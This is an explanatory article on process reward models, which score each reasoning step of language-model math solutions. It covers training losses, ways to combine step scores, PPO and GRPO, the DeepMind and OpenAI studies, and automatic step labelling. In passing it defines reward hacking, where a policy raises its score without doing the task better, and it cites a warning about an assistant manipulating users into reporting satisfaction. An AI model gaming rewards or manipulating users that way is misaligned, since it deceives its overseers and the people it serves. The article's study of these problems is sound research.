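# Process reward models: verifying reasoning step by step in the training of language models

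## What is a process reward model?

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a written solution, whereas simpler checking methods score only the result. The solutions usually come from a large language model that works through a problem line by line, a format researchers call chain of thought. Developers use the step scores to pick the best of several attempts and to train the language model itself. Most published work is about mathematics, because a program can check the answer and a person can usually tell whether a step is correct.

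Two early studies gave the idea its present form. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared rewarding each reasoning step with rewarding only the final answer on grade-school word problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) made the same comparison on harder problems and released about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps.

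A short piece of algebra shows what is at stake. The problem is to solve (x² − 9)/(x − 3) + 2 = 10, and a model writes:

1. The denominator cannot be zero, so x ≠ 3.
2. Subtract 2 from both sides: (x² − 9)/(x − 3) = 8.
3. A fraction can be divided term by term. Since x²/x = x and −9/−3 = 3, we get x + 3 = 8.
4. Subtract 3 from both sides: x = 5.

The answer is right, but step 3 is wrong because fractions can't be divided term by term. The same rule would turn (x² + 9)/(x + 3) into x + 3, but at x = 1 the fraction equals 2.5 and x + 3 equals 4. The rule gives the right result here only because x² − 9 factors into (x − 3)(x + 3), a step missing from the solution.

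An outcome check is a rule or program that tests only the final result. It compares 5 with the reference answer and returns "correct". A step verifier, which is anything that judges single steps, should pass steps 1 and 2 and flag step 3. A trace error is a reasoning mistake in a solution whose final answer is right, and real models make such mistakes. In a sample from Uesato and colleagues, a model must calculate how many face masks a man uses in two days. It writes that "there are 2 days in a day", doubles the daily figure and gets the correct total of 12.

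### The parts and their names

The policy is the language model in training, seen as a rule for choosing what to write next given the problem and the steps so far. A step is one unit of written reasoning that receives its own score, usually a line or a paragraph. The boundaries between steps are a matter of convention. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put each step on a new line. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, split the text at blank lines. According to *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025), other researchers split it where the model is very unsure of its next word.

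An outcome reward model (ORM) is a learned model that scores a whole solution, and its training labels record only whether the final answer was right. Once trained, it needs no reference answer, so unlike an outcome check it can grade solutions to new problems. It differs from a PRM mainly in its labels. The ORM of Uesato and colleagues also produced a score after every step, but each score was trained to predict whether the final answer was right.

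A PRM takes in a problem and a solution with a marker after each step, and returns a score between 0 and 1 at each marker. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) stresses that each score depends only on the text before its marker. A PRM can therefore score an unfinished solution, which makes it possible to abandon a bad attempt early. Builders usually start from a pretrained language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a small classifier, though Lightman and colleagues kept that part and had the model predict each label as a word.

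Training compares the scores with labels. For a solution with K labelled steps, let yᵢ be 1 if step i is correct and 0 if not, and let rᵢ be the PRM's score for that step. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy, here in the form that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives for a single solution:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\,y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\right]$$

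Only one of the two terms counts for any given step. If the PRM gives the four algebra steps scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.90, step 3, which has label 0, adds −log 0.70, or about 0.36, to the loss. A score of 0.95 on that step would have added about 3.0, because the loss penalizes confident mistakes most heavily.

Step 4 is hard to label because the subtraction is correct, but it is applied to an equation that the solution had not validly derived. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) makes the general point that steps after an error inherit it, so their own correctness is ill-defined. Lightman and colleagues had labellers stop at the first wrong step, and *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) does the same. Uesato and colleagues instead marked every step from the first major mistake onward as incorrect.

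The choice of convention changes what the 0.90 on step 4 means. A PRM whose labels stop at the first error has been trained only on steps whose earlier steps were all correct, so its 0.90 rates step 4 on the assumption that everything before it is correct. Under the other convention, the label for step 4 is 0, so a score of 0.90 is inaccurate. To turn scores into a verdict, users set a threshold, usually 0.5, and treat the first step below it as the first error, which is step 3 in the example.

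### Two things a score can mean

So far, a high score has meant that the reasoning is correct up to a given step. Many PRMs instead estimate how likely the solution is to reach the right final answer from that step. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". It measures this by having a model finish the solution several times from that step and checking the answers, so no human has to judge the step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the literature uses the name PRM for both kinds of model.

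The two meanings often give similar scores, since a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. They give different scores to step 3 of the algebra. The step is invalid, so its correctness score should be low. But it ends in x + 3 = 8, from which almost any model will reach x = 5, so its score for future success should be close to 1. The scores also differ for a mistake that the solver is likely to notice and fix two lines later.

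A step can also be correct and still lower the chance of a right answer. Suppose that after step 2 the model had squared both sides, giving (x² − 9)²/(x − 3)² = 64. This is valid, since equal quantities have equal squares, but it makes the problem harder and introduces a false solution, x = −11, which a careless solver may report. Lightman and colleagues saw such steps often enough to give them their own label, "neutral", which covers steps that are technically valid but subtly misleading or a poor suggestion. In the first phase of their data collection, labellers rated several candidates for each step, and the solution continued from a random one of those rated positive, or from a neutral one if there were none. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of reasonable remarks that made hardly any progress.

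A score that predicts future success also depends on which model continues the solution. A strong model can recover from an error that a weak one cannot, and a weak model can fail even when every step so far is correct. Zhang and colleagues distinguish PRMs, which judge whether the current step is correct, from value models, which predict whether the solution will succeed. They argue that training a PRM on estimates of future success makes it partly a value model. The distinction seems right, though it is not always kept in practice. Uesato and colleagues had annotators judge correctness, but the annotators were to count a step as a major mistake if the solution could no longer succeed without undoing it.

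### From step scores to one score

Comparing whole solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into a single number. The standard setting is best-of-N, which samples N solutions to the same problem and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. Three common rules for combining scores give very different results for a solution whose steps score 0.98, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.90.

| Rule | Score for the solution | What drives it |
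|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.30 | the weakest step |
| Product | about 0.25 | every step, with doubts accumulating |
| Last step | 0.90 | the final step alone |

*VersaPRM* (2025) also lists the plain average, here 0.78, which lets three good steps dilute a bad one.

Multiplying the step scores is most clearly justified when each score is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier ones were, because the product is then the probability that the whole solution is right. Gadetsky and colleagues use the same relation to calculate the probability that the first error occurs at each step. In the example, this gives 2% for step 1, 5% for step 2, 65% for step 3, 3% for step 4, and 25% for no error.

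Multiplying the step scores penalizes longer solutions. Twenty steps at 0.97 each multiply to 0.54, while five steps at 0.90 multiply to 0.59, so the shorter solution scores higher although each of its steps is more doubtful. Taking the minimum avoids this but ignores every step except the worst. The two methods performed similarly in Lightman and colleagues' experiments. Picking from 1,860 samples per problem, and treating neutral steps as correct, they solved 78.2% of test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

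Taking the minimum or the product of the step scores is misleading when the scores estimate future success. Suppose a solver finds the key idea halfway through a hard problem, and the success estimates are 0.20, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.95. The early scores are low only because the hard part was still ahead. The minimum is 0.20 and the product is 0.04, yet the solution is very probably right. The last score already reflects everything before it. Zhang and colleagues make this argument and tested it in best-of-N selection. For PRMs trained on estimates of future success, the last score clearly beat the minimum and the product. For PRMs trained on correctness labels from humans or another language model, the minimum and the product beat the last score.

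Researchers do not always choose a rule for combining step scores that suits the labels used in training. Wang and colleagues trained on labels of future success but took the minimum step score, following earlier practice. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) applies the last-step rule to all the PRMs in its best-of-N comparison. A gap of a point or two between two PRMs can therefore partly reflect how the experimenters combined the scores.

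### Choosing answers and training the policy

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the uses of PRMs into two groups. Methods in the first group use extra computation when the model answers a question. They include best-of-N, as well as search methods that score partial solutions and drop the weak ones before they are finished. These methods leave the policy unchanged and require additional samples for every question.

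The second use is reinforcement learning, which does change the policy. The policy writes several solutions to a problem, and an outcome check, an ORM or a PRM gives each one a reward score. An optimizer then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring text more likely and low-scoring text less likely, and the cycle repeats over many problems. A PRM that works well for choosing among samples may still fail here, because the policy can learn to raise its score without doing the task better, which is known as reward hacking.

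Raw scores are a poor guide to which actions training should make more likely. The policy learns much more from a right answer to a problem it nearly always fails than to one it nearly always solves. Training algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is how much better an action scores than the policy's average from the same point. If right answers score 1, wrong answers score 0 and the policy succeeds 90% of the time, a right answer has an advantage of 0.1 and a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.9.

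The two algorithms that recur in this field differ mainly in how they estimate that average. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value model, to predict at each token (a word or piece of a word) how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the reward that actually followed minus that prediction. PPO also limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy. It computes the ratio of a piece of text's new probability to its old one. Once that ratio passes a set limit in the desired direction, such as 1.2 for text with a positive advantage, the text no longer contributes to the update.

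Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, keeps a similar limit but drops the value model. It samples a group of answers to the same question and calculates each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Lambert points out that dropping the value model saves the memory a second large network would occupy and avoids the trouble of training it well.

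GRPO usually gives every token in an answer the same advantage. An outcome check passes the algebra solution above, so if the other answers in its group do worse, all four steps become more likely, including the false rule about fractions. If a solution has nine good steps but fails because of a slip in the tenth, and the other answers do better, all ten steps become less likely. The credit assignment problem is working out which parts of a long sequence deserve the credit or blame for its result. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) treats this problem as the central bottleneck in reinforcement learning for language models and argues that it gets worse as the sequences grow longer and more complex.

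PPO's value model helps somewhat because it can estimate that a solution became less likely to succeed at a certain token, but it has to learn this from final rewards. Lightman and colleagues describe the same difficulty in training an ORM. On hard problems most sampled solutions contain an error, so another "wrong" label adds little information, whereas a step label locates the error and shows how much of the work before it was sound. Wang and colleagues applied step-level feedback directly to the policy by running PPO with a reward at the end of each step instead of the conventional single reward at the end of the answer. With a PRM that scores correctness, step 3 of the algebra could then receive its own low reward even though x = 5 is right.

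## What did the first studies with human-labelled steps find?

Uesato and colleagues trained policies with several kinds of feedback, then had people check the policies' solutions for bad reasoning. Lightman and colleagues collected far more labels, on harder problems, but used them only to train verifiers that choose among finished solutions. The two studies' results seem at first to conflict.

### Trace error on grade-school problems

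The DeepMind team used a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They reported final-answer error, the share of the 1,319 test problems that a model gets wrong, and trace error, the share of solutions with correct final answers that contain at least one wrong step. The team had no reliable program for detecting wrong steps, so raters read 200 such solutions from each of ten models.

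A tutoring program can discard a worked solution with a wrong final answer, but it can't easily filter out one that makes a mistake along the way and still reaches the right answer. In one test problem, a classroom has 30 boys, three times as many girls as boys, and a tenth as many nongendered children as boys. A model trained against final answers wrote that there are 3 boys, repeated for about a dozen lines that there are three times as many girls as boys, and then added 90, 30 and 3 to get the correct total of 123.

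For the PRM's training data, annotators compared a model's solution with the reference solution and marked the first major mistake, if there was one. The team chose hard cases for labelling, taking three solutions to each problem where the policy's most common answer was wrong. Of 91 candidate annotators, 21 passed a qualifying test, and the team later dropped the labels of four who disagreed too often with the others. This left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels. Because this is a small dataset for training a large model, the team started the PRM from the ORM's weights. The ORM needed no annotators, because a program could grade its training data (96 solutions per problem) against the answer key.

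### Three training loops

All three of the study's training loops are forms of expert iteration, a simpler method than PPO or GRPO. The policy writes many attempts at each training problem, a selection rule keeps the good ones, and the policy then trains to imitate them. The team ran five rounds of this and kept the best of the five policies. Rejected attempts play no part in the training, so nothing pushes the policy directly away from a bad step. The loops differ in the selection rule:

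- **Final-answer loop:** the policy writes 96 full solutions, and the rule keeps solutions whose answer matches the key.
- **ORM loop:** the policy writes 96 full solutions, and the rule keeps the one with the highest ORM score.
- **PRM loop:** the policy writes 96 candidates for the next step only. The rule keeps the candidate with the highest PRM score, and the policy continues from there until it gives an answer or reaches 15 steps.

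The policies also had different starting points. Some began with only five worked examples in the prompt, while others had first been trained on the roughly 7,100 human-written solutions in GSM8K. Uesato and colleagues count this training as process supervision because it teaches the model every step. They ran the PRM loop only on policies that had this training.

At test time, each policy generated 96 solutions per problem. The team chose the final answer either by majority vote or by adding up a reward model's scores for all solutions that shared an answer and picking the answer with the largest total.

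| Starting point | Training loop | Answer chosen by | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Final-answer | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | None | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions | Final-answer | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Five examples | Final-answer | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five examples | ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
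| Human solutions | None | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | None | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions | Final-answer | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human solutions | ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows show the study's best-known result. A policy trained only on final answers solved about as many problems as one that imitated human solutions, but its reasoning was much worse. The similar scores came despite a large difference in guidance, since an answer key supplies one to four tokens per problem and a written solution supplies hundreds. Uesato and colleagues summarize the difference in reasoning as a best trace error of 12.4% when training directly against final answers, compared with 3.8% for their best process-based method, the PRM loop.

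That summary omits a row of the paper's table. The 12.4% trace error came from a policy that started from five examples. The same final-answer loop gave a trace error of 3.7% when it started from a policy that had already learned from human solutions, with the same ORM choosing the answers. With majority voting, the loop changed that policy's trace error only from 11.4% to 12.1%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Training on final answers seems to have done little harm to a policy that had already learned good reasoning, but not to have corrected the bad reasoning of one that hadn't. The experiment is therefore better evidence for teaching good steps at some stage than for using a PRM inside the training loop.

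The trace-error figures are also noisy. Two raters judged each solution, and the table averages their verdicts. If an error counts only when both raters saw it, the 12.4% falls to 2.1% (about four solutions) and the 3.8% to 0.5% (about one). If it counts when either rater saw it, the figures are 22.8% and 7.1%. The raters gave the same overall verdict on 87% of solutions, but because most solutions were fine, they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.34. One of five randomly sampled trace errors was a blank line that an annotator had marked as a mistake. The difference between 3.4% and 3.8% is less than one solution in 200.

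The PRM loop did not stand out on final answers either. When each policy gave only its most likely solution, the one trained on human solutions got the final answer wrong 41.1% of the time. The final-answer loop lowered this to 35.0%, the PRM loop to 34.4% and the ORM loop to 31.2%. This may be partly because the PRM loop chose one step at a time. In separate tests without further training, the team found that choosing step by step worked slightly worse than choosing among whole solutions, largely because all 96 candidates for a step often made the same mistake.

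A reward model was very useful for deciding when to give no answer. When the policy trained on human solutions skipped the 30% of questions on which the PRM was least confident, its error on the rest fell fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%. The policy trained on final answers, starting from five examples, had only a threefold reduction with its ORM. Uesato and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a reward model's confidence is more reliable when the steps it scores are usually sound.

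### Why the outcome model learned to check steps

Training against an ORM, which was itself trained without step labels, gave the lowest trace error in the table, 3.4%. When training started from five examples, switching from the final-answer loop to the ORM loop cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%. Both rewards come from the same answer key, so the ORM must have learned something that the key does not contain.

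Uesato and colleagues found that the ORM's predictions after each step agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own outcome labels only 77% of the time. Some of this gap is expected. If a solution goes wrong only in its last line, every earlier step still gets the outcome label "incorrect", but nothing in those steps reveals the coming mistake, so an accurate ORM rates them highly. However, the ORM also agreed more with the human labels on the last step alone, where the two kinds of label differ only for right answers with wrong reasoning.

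The team's explanation is that a language model can more easily check whether a step follows than work out the answer internally and compare. A result on trace error supports this: choosing answers with the ORM instead of by majority vote reduced the trace error of the policy trained on human solutions from 11.4% to 4.4%. Since trace error is measured only on solutions with the right answer, a model that checked only the answer would not be expected to favour the well-reasoned ones.

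This finding may not carry over to other subjects. In arithmetic, a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, so a model trained on final answers also learns indirectly about the steps. Uesato and colleagues warn that in other settings bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

### 800,000 labels on harder problems

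By 2023 GPT-4 could solve about 92% of GSM8K, as Lightman noted in the talk *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision* (2023). The OpenAI team therefore used MATH, a dataset of problems at high-school competition level. Checking their solutions takes some training, and many of the labellers were doctoral students in mathematics or physics. Labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions before joining the main phase.

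Besides the neutral label, labellers could mark a step positive if it was correct and made progress, or negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable. They could see the correct final answer but no worked solution, because the team did not want to bias them towards one route. DeepMind's annotators, by contrast, had seen the reference solution. The dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels, roughly 80 times as many as in the earlier study, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The problems include 4,500 from the MATH test set, which left 500 for testing.

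Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling each solution at the first negative step to keep the comparison with outcome labels fair. For a correct solution, both kinds of label give the same information, and for an incorrect one, the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. Stopping there also keeps the labelling effort similar, because someone judging a solution without an answer key has to look for the first mistake anyway.

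The first-error convention suits short solutions better than the long reasoning of newer models, which often make a mistake and then correct it. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested three public PRMs on two sets of solutions that all reached the right answer. In one set every step was correct, and in the other the solver had made an error and then fixed it. The best PRM accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the corrected ones. The worst accepted 79% and 27%.

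A PRM trained to find the first error should reject the second set, so some of this drop is expected under that convention. The convention can't explain all of it, because the PRM with the largest drop came from the Math-Shepherd project and was trained on estimates of future success. Still, rejecting corrected solutions is a flaw in a verifier meant to find right answers. Yang and colleagues propose labelling a step after an error as correct if it repairs the error or starts a sound new approach, and as incorrect if it builds on the error.

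### Choosing which solutions to label

Most of the solutions in PRM800K reach a wrong answer because the OpenAI team deliberately selected such solutions for labelling. The team ranked the policy's solutions with its current best PRM and sent labellers the highest-scoring ones that ended in a wrong answer. The PRM must be mistaken about at least one step of such a solution, so the labels are likely to be useful for training it, whereas labels for a solution with an obvious error add little. The team repeated this over ten rounds, retraining the PRM between rounds. Only 14% of the solutions in the final dataset reach the right answer, although 73% of the labelled steps are correct.

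Collecting a second human dataset without this selection would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues estimated the benefit in a simulation, using their large PRM instead of humans to label solutions. A small PRM scored 1,000 solutions per problem, and 80% of those chosen for labelling were the wrong solutions it rated most convincing. Judging by the slopes of the fitted lines, this was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions at random. In the talk, Lightman described the selected data as "a little bit better, but not a lot better". The team also tried retraining the small PRM between rounds, which was closer to what they had done with human labels, but this was unstable and brought no further gain.

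Later work supports the idea in a different form. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) selects solutions for which the PRM's prediction is uncertain, either because its score is far from both 0 and 1 or because several copies of its scoring layer give different scores. Training on these solutions, labelled by a language model instead of people, worked as well as training on the full dataset at half the labelling cost.

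### Picking one solution out of 1,860

The policy was a version of GPT-4 with extra training on mathematical text, and it wrote 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 test problems. The PRM's choice was right for 78.2% of the problems, the ORM's for 72.4% and the majority vote for 69.6%. The PRM's lead grew as the number of solutions increased. By January 2026, the top score on Vals AI's *MATH 500*, a leaderboard built on 500 problems from the same dataset, had reached 96.4%. Vals AI no longer runs new models on this leaderboard.

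Lightman and colleagues also split the problems into five groups by difficulty, and the PRM did best in all of them. On the easiest fifth, the ORM got slightly worse as the number of solutions grew, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the ORM scores highly. The PRM's performance held steady on these problems, but it also accepted some wrong solutions. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls in the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to match again. The policy's solution, which the PRM accepted, counted five favourable outcomes out of 30, one for each colour, and gave the answer 1/6. But Bob has two balls of the colour he received and can return either, so there are ten favourable outcomes and the answer is 1/3.

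The ORM and PRM in the main comparison had different training data. The ORM had trained on about ten times as many solutions, drawn at random, while the PRM had trained on a set chosen to be difficult. To compare them on the same solutions, the team repeated the experiment with models pretrained with about 200 times less computation. It labelled identical sets of solutions, from 1 to 200 per problem, in three ways: step by step with the large PRM, as whole solutions with the large PRM, and as whole solutions with the answer key. Step labels gave the best verifier at every dataset size, followed by whole-solution labels from the large PRM and then those from the answer key.

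The comparison separates two advantages of step labels. The gap between second and third place arises because the answer key accepts solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, while the large PRM filters many of these out. The gap between first and second place comes from knowing where the error is, though Lightman thought that much more outcome data might close it.

Some MATH problems had probably appeared in GPT-4's training data, so the team also tested the methods on 234 questions from recent physics, chemistry, calculus and mathematics competition exams. Choosing from 100 solutions per question, the PRM got 72.9% right, the ORM 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%. The PRM scored highest on every exam, though sometimes by only a few questions. In calculus, it got 39 out of 45 right, and the majority vote got 36. The ORM did worse than the majority vote in calculus, chemistry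 and physics, and beat it overall only because it did better on the competition problems.

None of these experiments trained a policy with the PRM, and Lightman and colleagues state plainly that they did not try to improve the policy with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), opens by claiming that the company had trained a model "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning", which sounds like reinforcement learning with step rewards. The announcement's safety argument, that process supervision teaches a model to reason in ways people endorse, also concerns a kind of training that the study did not carry out. Lightman called it an open question how to use the labels to train better solvers, and found it odd that GPT-4 could learn to recognize wrong steps but still wrote them.

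### Why the two studies seemed to disagree

The studies are most comparable when they use a reward model to choose among solutions from a fixed policy. In this setting, replacing the ORM with the PRM reduced final-answer error from 14.8% to 14.1% on GSM8K and from 27.6% to 21.8% on MATH.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the amount of data. DeepMind's PRM had 1,560 labelled solutions, while its ORM had 96 for every training problem. In OpenAI's small-scale experiments, a little step supervision and a lot of outcome supervision also gave similar results, and step supervision did clearly better only when both verifiers trained on the same number of solutions. Uesato and colleagues say outcome supervision needs less data because an answer key takes little human work, whereas Lightman and colleagues say process supervision used less in the earlier study, which is true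 of the number of solutions in the reward models' training sets.

The difficulty of the problems probably matters too. On grade-school problems, the ORM had learned to approximate the step labels, so training on the labels themselves added little. On competition problems, more attempts fail, and an outcome label does not show which step went wrong. But OpenAI's PRM also outperformed the ORM on the easiest fifth of its problems, so difficulty alone is a weaker explanation than the amount of data.

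The studies also measured different things. DeepMind's finding of similar final-answer error comes mainly from comparing two ways to train a policy, imitating human solutions and reinforcing right answers, neither of which uses a PRM. DeepMind based its case for supervising steps on trace error. OpenAI graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers and did not report trace error. Its 5.8-point gain over the ORM is therefore a gain in right answers, and it is unknown how many of those answers came from bad reasoning.

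## How are steps labelled without human annotators?

Labelling PRM800K required annotators who could follow competition mathematics line by line, and few research groups can afford to hire them. Most later PRMs are trained on labels generated by software. The most common method needs only a set of problems with known answers and a language model to attempt them.

### Finishing the solution from each step

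Math-Shepherd, introduced earlier, rates a step by how often a model reaches the right answer from there. The model that finishes the solutions is called the completer, and the resulting labels are called Monte Carlo labels because they rest on random sampling. For N completions with final answers a₁ to a_N and a reference answer a*, Wang and colleagues define a hard label and a soft label:

$$y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for at least one } j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

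If three of eight completions are right, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375.

To build the training set, models with 7 and 13 billion parameters each wrote 15 solutions to every training problem in GSM8K and MATH. A 7B completer then finished each solution eight times from every step. After removing duplicates, the team had about 170,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. They trained their PRM on the hard labels mainly for convenience, because a language model can learn a yes-or-no label as another word to predict.

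The team also labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70B completer and four completions per step, the hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time. Older automatic methods, which compared each step with the steps of a reference solution, reached 76% at best. But the hard labels became less accurate with more than four completions, and the completer did much worse when the team removed the test questions from its training data. The method therefore works best on problems that the completer can already solve reliably.

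### Searching for the first error

At eight completions per step, a ten-step solution needs 80, each of which may be several hundred words long. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) reduced the computation by looking only for the first error. Their algorithm, OmegaPRM, finds it by binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of steps where the error can be.

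Suppose a 16-step solution ends in a wrong answer and its first error is in step 7. The completer first continues the solution from the end of step 8. All eight completions fail, so the error is probably in the first half. At least one completion from the end of step 4 succeeds, so the search treats steps 1 to 4 as correct. The same happens after step 6. All eight completions fail after step 7, so step 7 is the first error. The search tested four steps with 32 completions, whereas testing every step would have taken 128.

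The drawback of this saving is that each probe now determines the labels of several steps. If the first eight steps are correct but the problem is so hard that all eight completions fail, the search moves to the wrong half and eventually labels a correct step as wrong.

Luo and colleagues also reused the completions. Many of them start from a promising prefix and still end in a wrong answer, so each contains an error of its own to search for. The algorithm stores them in a tree and gives each a priority:

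$$Q = 0.5^{\,1-m} \times 0.9^{\,n/500}$$

m is the share of completions from the prefix that succeeded, and n is the length of this completion in tokens. A failed completion of 500 tokens has a priority of 0.84 if 90% of completions from the same prefix succeeded, and 0.48 if only 10% did. The idea comes from Lightman and colleagues, who preferred convincing wrong solutions. A separate term steers the search towards prefixes it has rarely visited.

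The team reports that, with the same computing budget, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels and step-by-step completion produced 200,000, a 75-fold difference. Binary search alone cuts the work on a 16-step solution by a factor of four, so much of the remaining difference presumably comes from the tree. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, nevertheless chose plain Monte Carlo labelling for their large dataset. Tree search is hard to spread over many processors because each move depends on the one before, and the trees take up a lot of memory. The plain method ran faster and gave them labels of similar quality.

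### Two kinds of wrong label

A correct step is mislabelled when every completion from it fails, and a wrong step is mislabelled when at least one completion still reaches the right answer. If the completer succeeds 5% of the time from a correct step, all eight completions fail with probability 0.95⁸, so the step has a 0.66 chance of being labelled "wrong". A wrong step from which the completer succeeds 20% of the time has a 0.83 chance of being labelled "correct", since the probability of at least one success in eight is 1 − 0.8⁸.

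| Completions | Chance that the correct step gets "wrong" | Chance that the wrong step gets "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 32 | 0.19 | over 0.99 |

With more completions, a correct step is less likely to be labelled wrong, but a wrong step is more likely to be labelled correct. This probably explains why accuracy peaked at four completions in the Math-Shepherd check. A 70B completer rarely fails on grade-school problems, so extra completions mostly gave it more chances to repair wrong steps. Soft labels do not solve the problem either, because with enough completions the wrong step's label settles at 0.20, higher than the correct step's 0.05.

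Filtering the questions helps somewhat. Luo and colleagues had the model attempt each question 32 times and dropped the questions it solved every time or never. They did this because the model can recover from almost any error on the easiest questions and fails from almost any step on the hardest.

Ding and colleagues measured the noise on ProcessBench, a benchmark of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. With eight completions per step, the Monte Carlo labels misplaced the first error in 51.8% of solutions with Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the completer and 56.2% with Llama-3.1-8B. These figures look much worse than Math-Shepherd's 86% accuracy, partly because they count whole solutions instead of steps. If each label is right 86% of the time, independently of the others, all the labels in a five-step solution are right only 47% of the time. ProcessBench also includes olympiad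 problems, which are far harder than those in GSM8K.

The completer tended to place the first error too early on questions it seldom solved from scratch. The stronger Qwen model tended to place the first error too late, typically by a few steps, on questions it usually solved, because it could still recover from the first mistake but not from later ones.

Ding and colleagues clean the labels using the completer's success rate from scratch, which they call its self-confidence. They keep only questions on which self-confidence is high. If a solution reaches the right answer, they mark every step correct, and they run completions only for solutions with wrong answers. In those solutions, steps well before the apparent first error get the label 1. The real error often lies in the two steps just before the apparent one, so each of these gets a soft label, which is the completer's success rate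 after that step divided by its self-confidence and capped at 1. If the completer solves the question 80% of the time from scratch but only 25% of the time after one of these steps, that step's label is 0.25/0.80, or about 0.31.

This reduced the share of misplaced errors to 29.4% for the Qwen completer and 19.1% for the Llama completer. A PRM trained on 197,000 solutions cleaned this way scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the same base model trained on the human-labelled PRM800K. However, the advantage came from the easier problems. On the two olympiad-level parts, the PRM trained on human labels was ahead by 4.8 and 0.1 points.

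The cleaning cannot remove trace errors, because it treats every step of a solution with the right answer as correct. The algebra solution from the first section would enter the training set with all four steps labelled correct. In a small check of 60 errors, the resulting PRM caught 15 of 20 calculation errors, but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual ones. This would be expected if the labels mostly captured mistakes that change the answer, but the sample is too small to show that they do.

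### Four training sets compared

Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM both reported that their automatic labels gave better verifiers than PRM800K for choosing among finished solutions. Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, found a similar ranking on that task but nearly the reverse when they tested whether PRMs could find errors. They trained 7B PRMs on four datasets. Two of these had the same 860,000 solutions and differed only in the source of the labels. One set of labels came from eight completions per step, and the other came from an LLM judge, a general language model (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) prompted to mark each step as right or wrong.

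| Source of labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| LLM judge (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The F1 score combines accuracy at locating the first error in flawed solutions with accuracy at accepting error-free ones. The PRM trained on human labels had the highest F1 score and used the least data, even though all the PRM800K problems come from MATH and half of the benchmark is harder than MATH.

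The Monte Carlo labels failed mainly on hard problems. On GSM8K, the PRM trained on them was the best of the four, with an F1 of 74.0. On Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, it found the first error in only 12% of flawed solutions and accepted only 54% of sound ones, while the PRM trained on the judge's labels accepted 95%. The Monte Carlo PRM probably rejected so many sound solutions because its training data included correct steps that were labelled wrong when the completers could not finish the problem from them.

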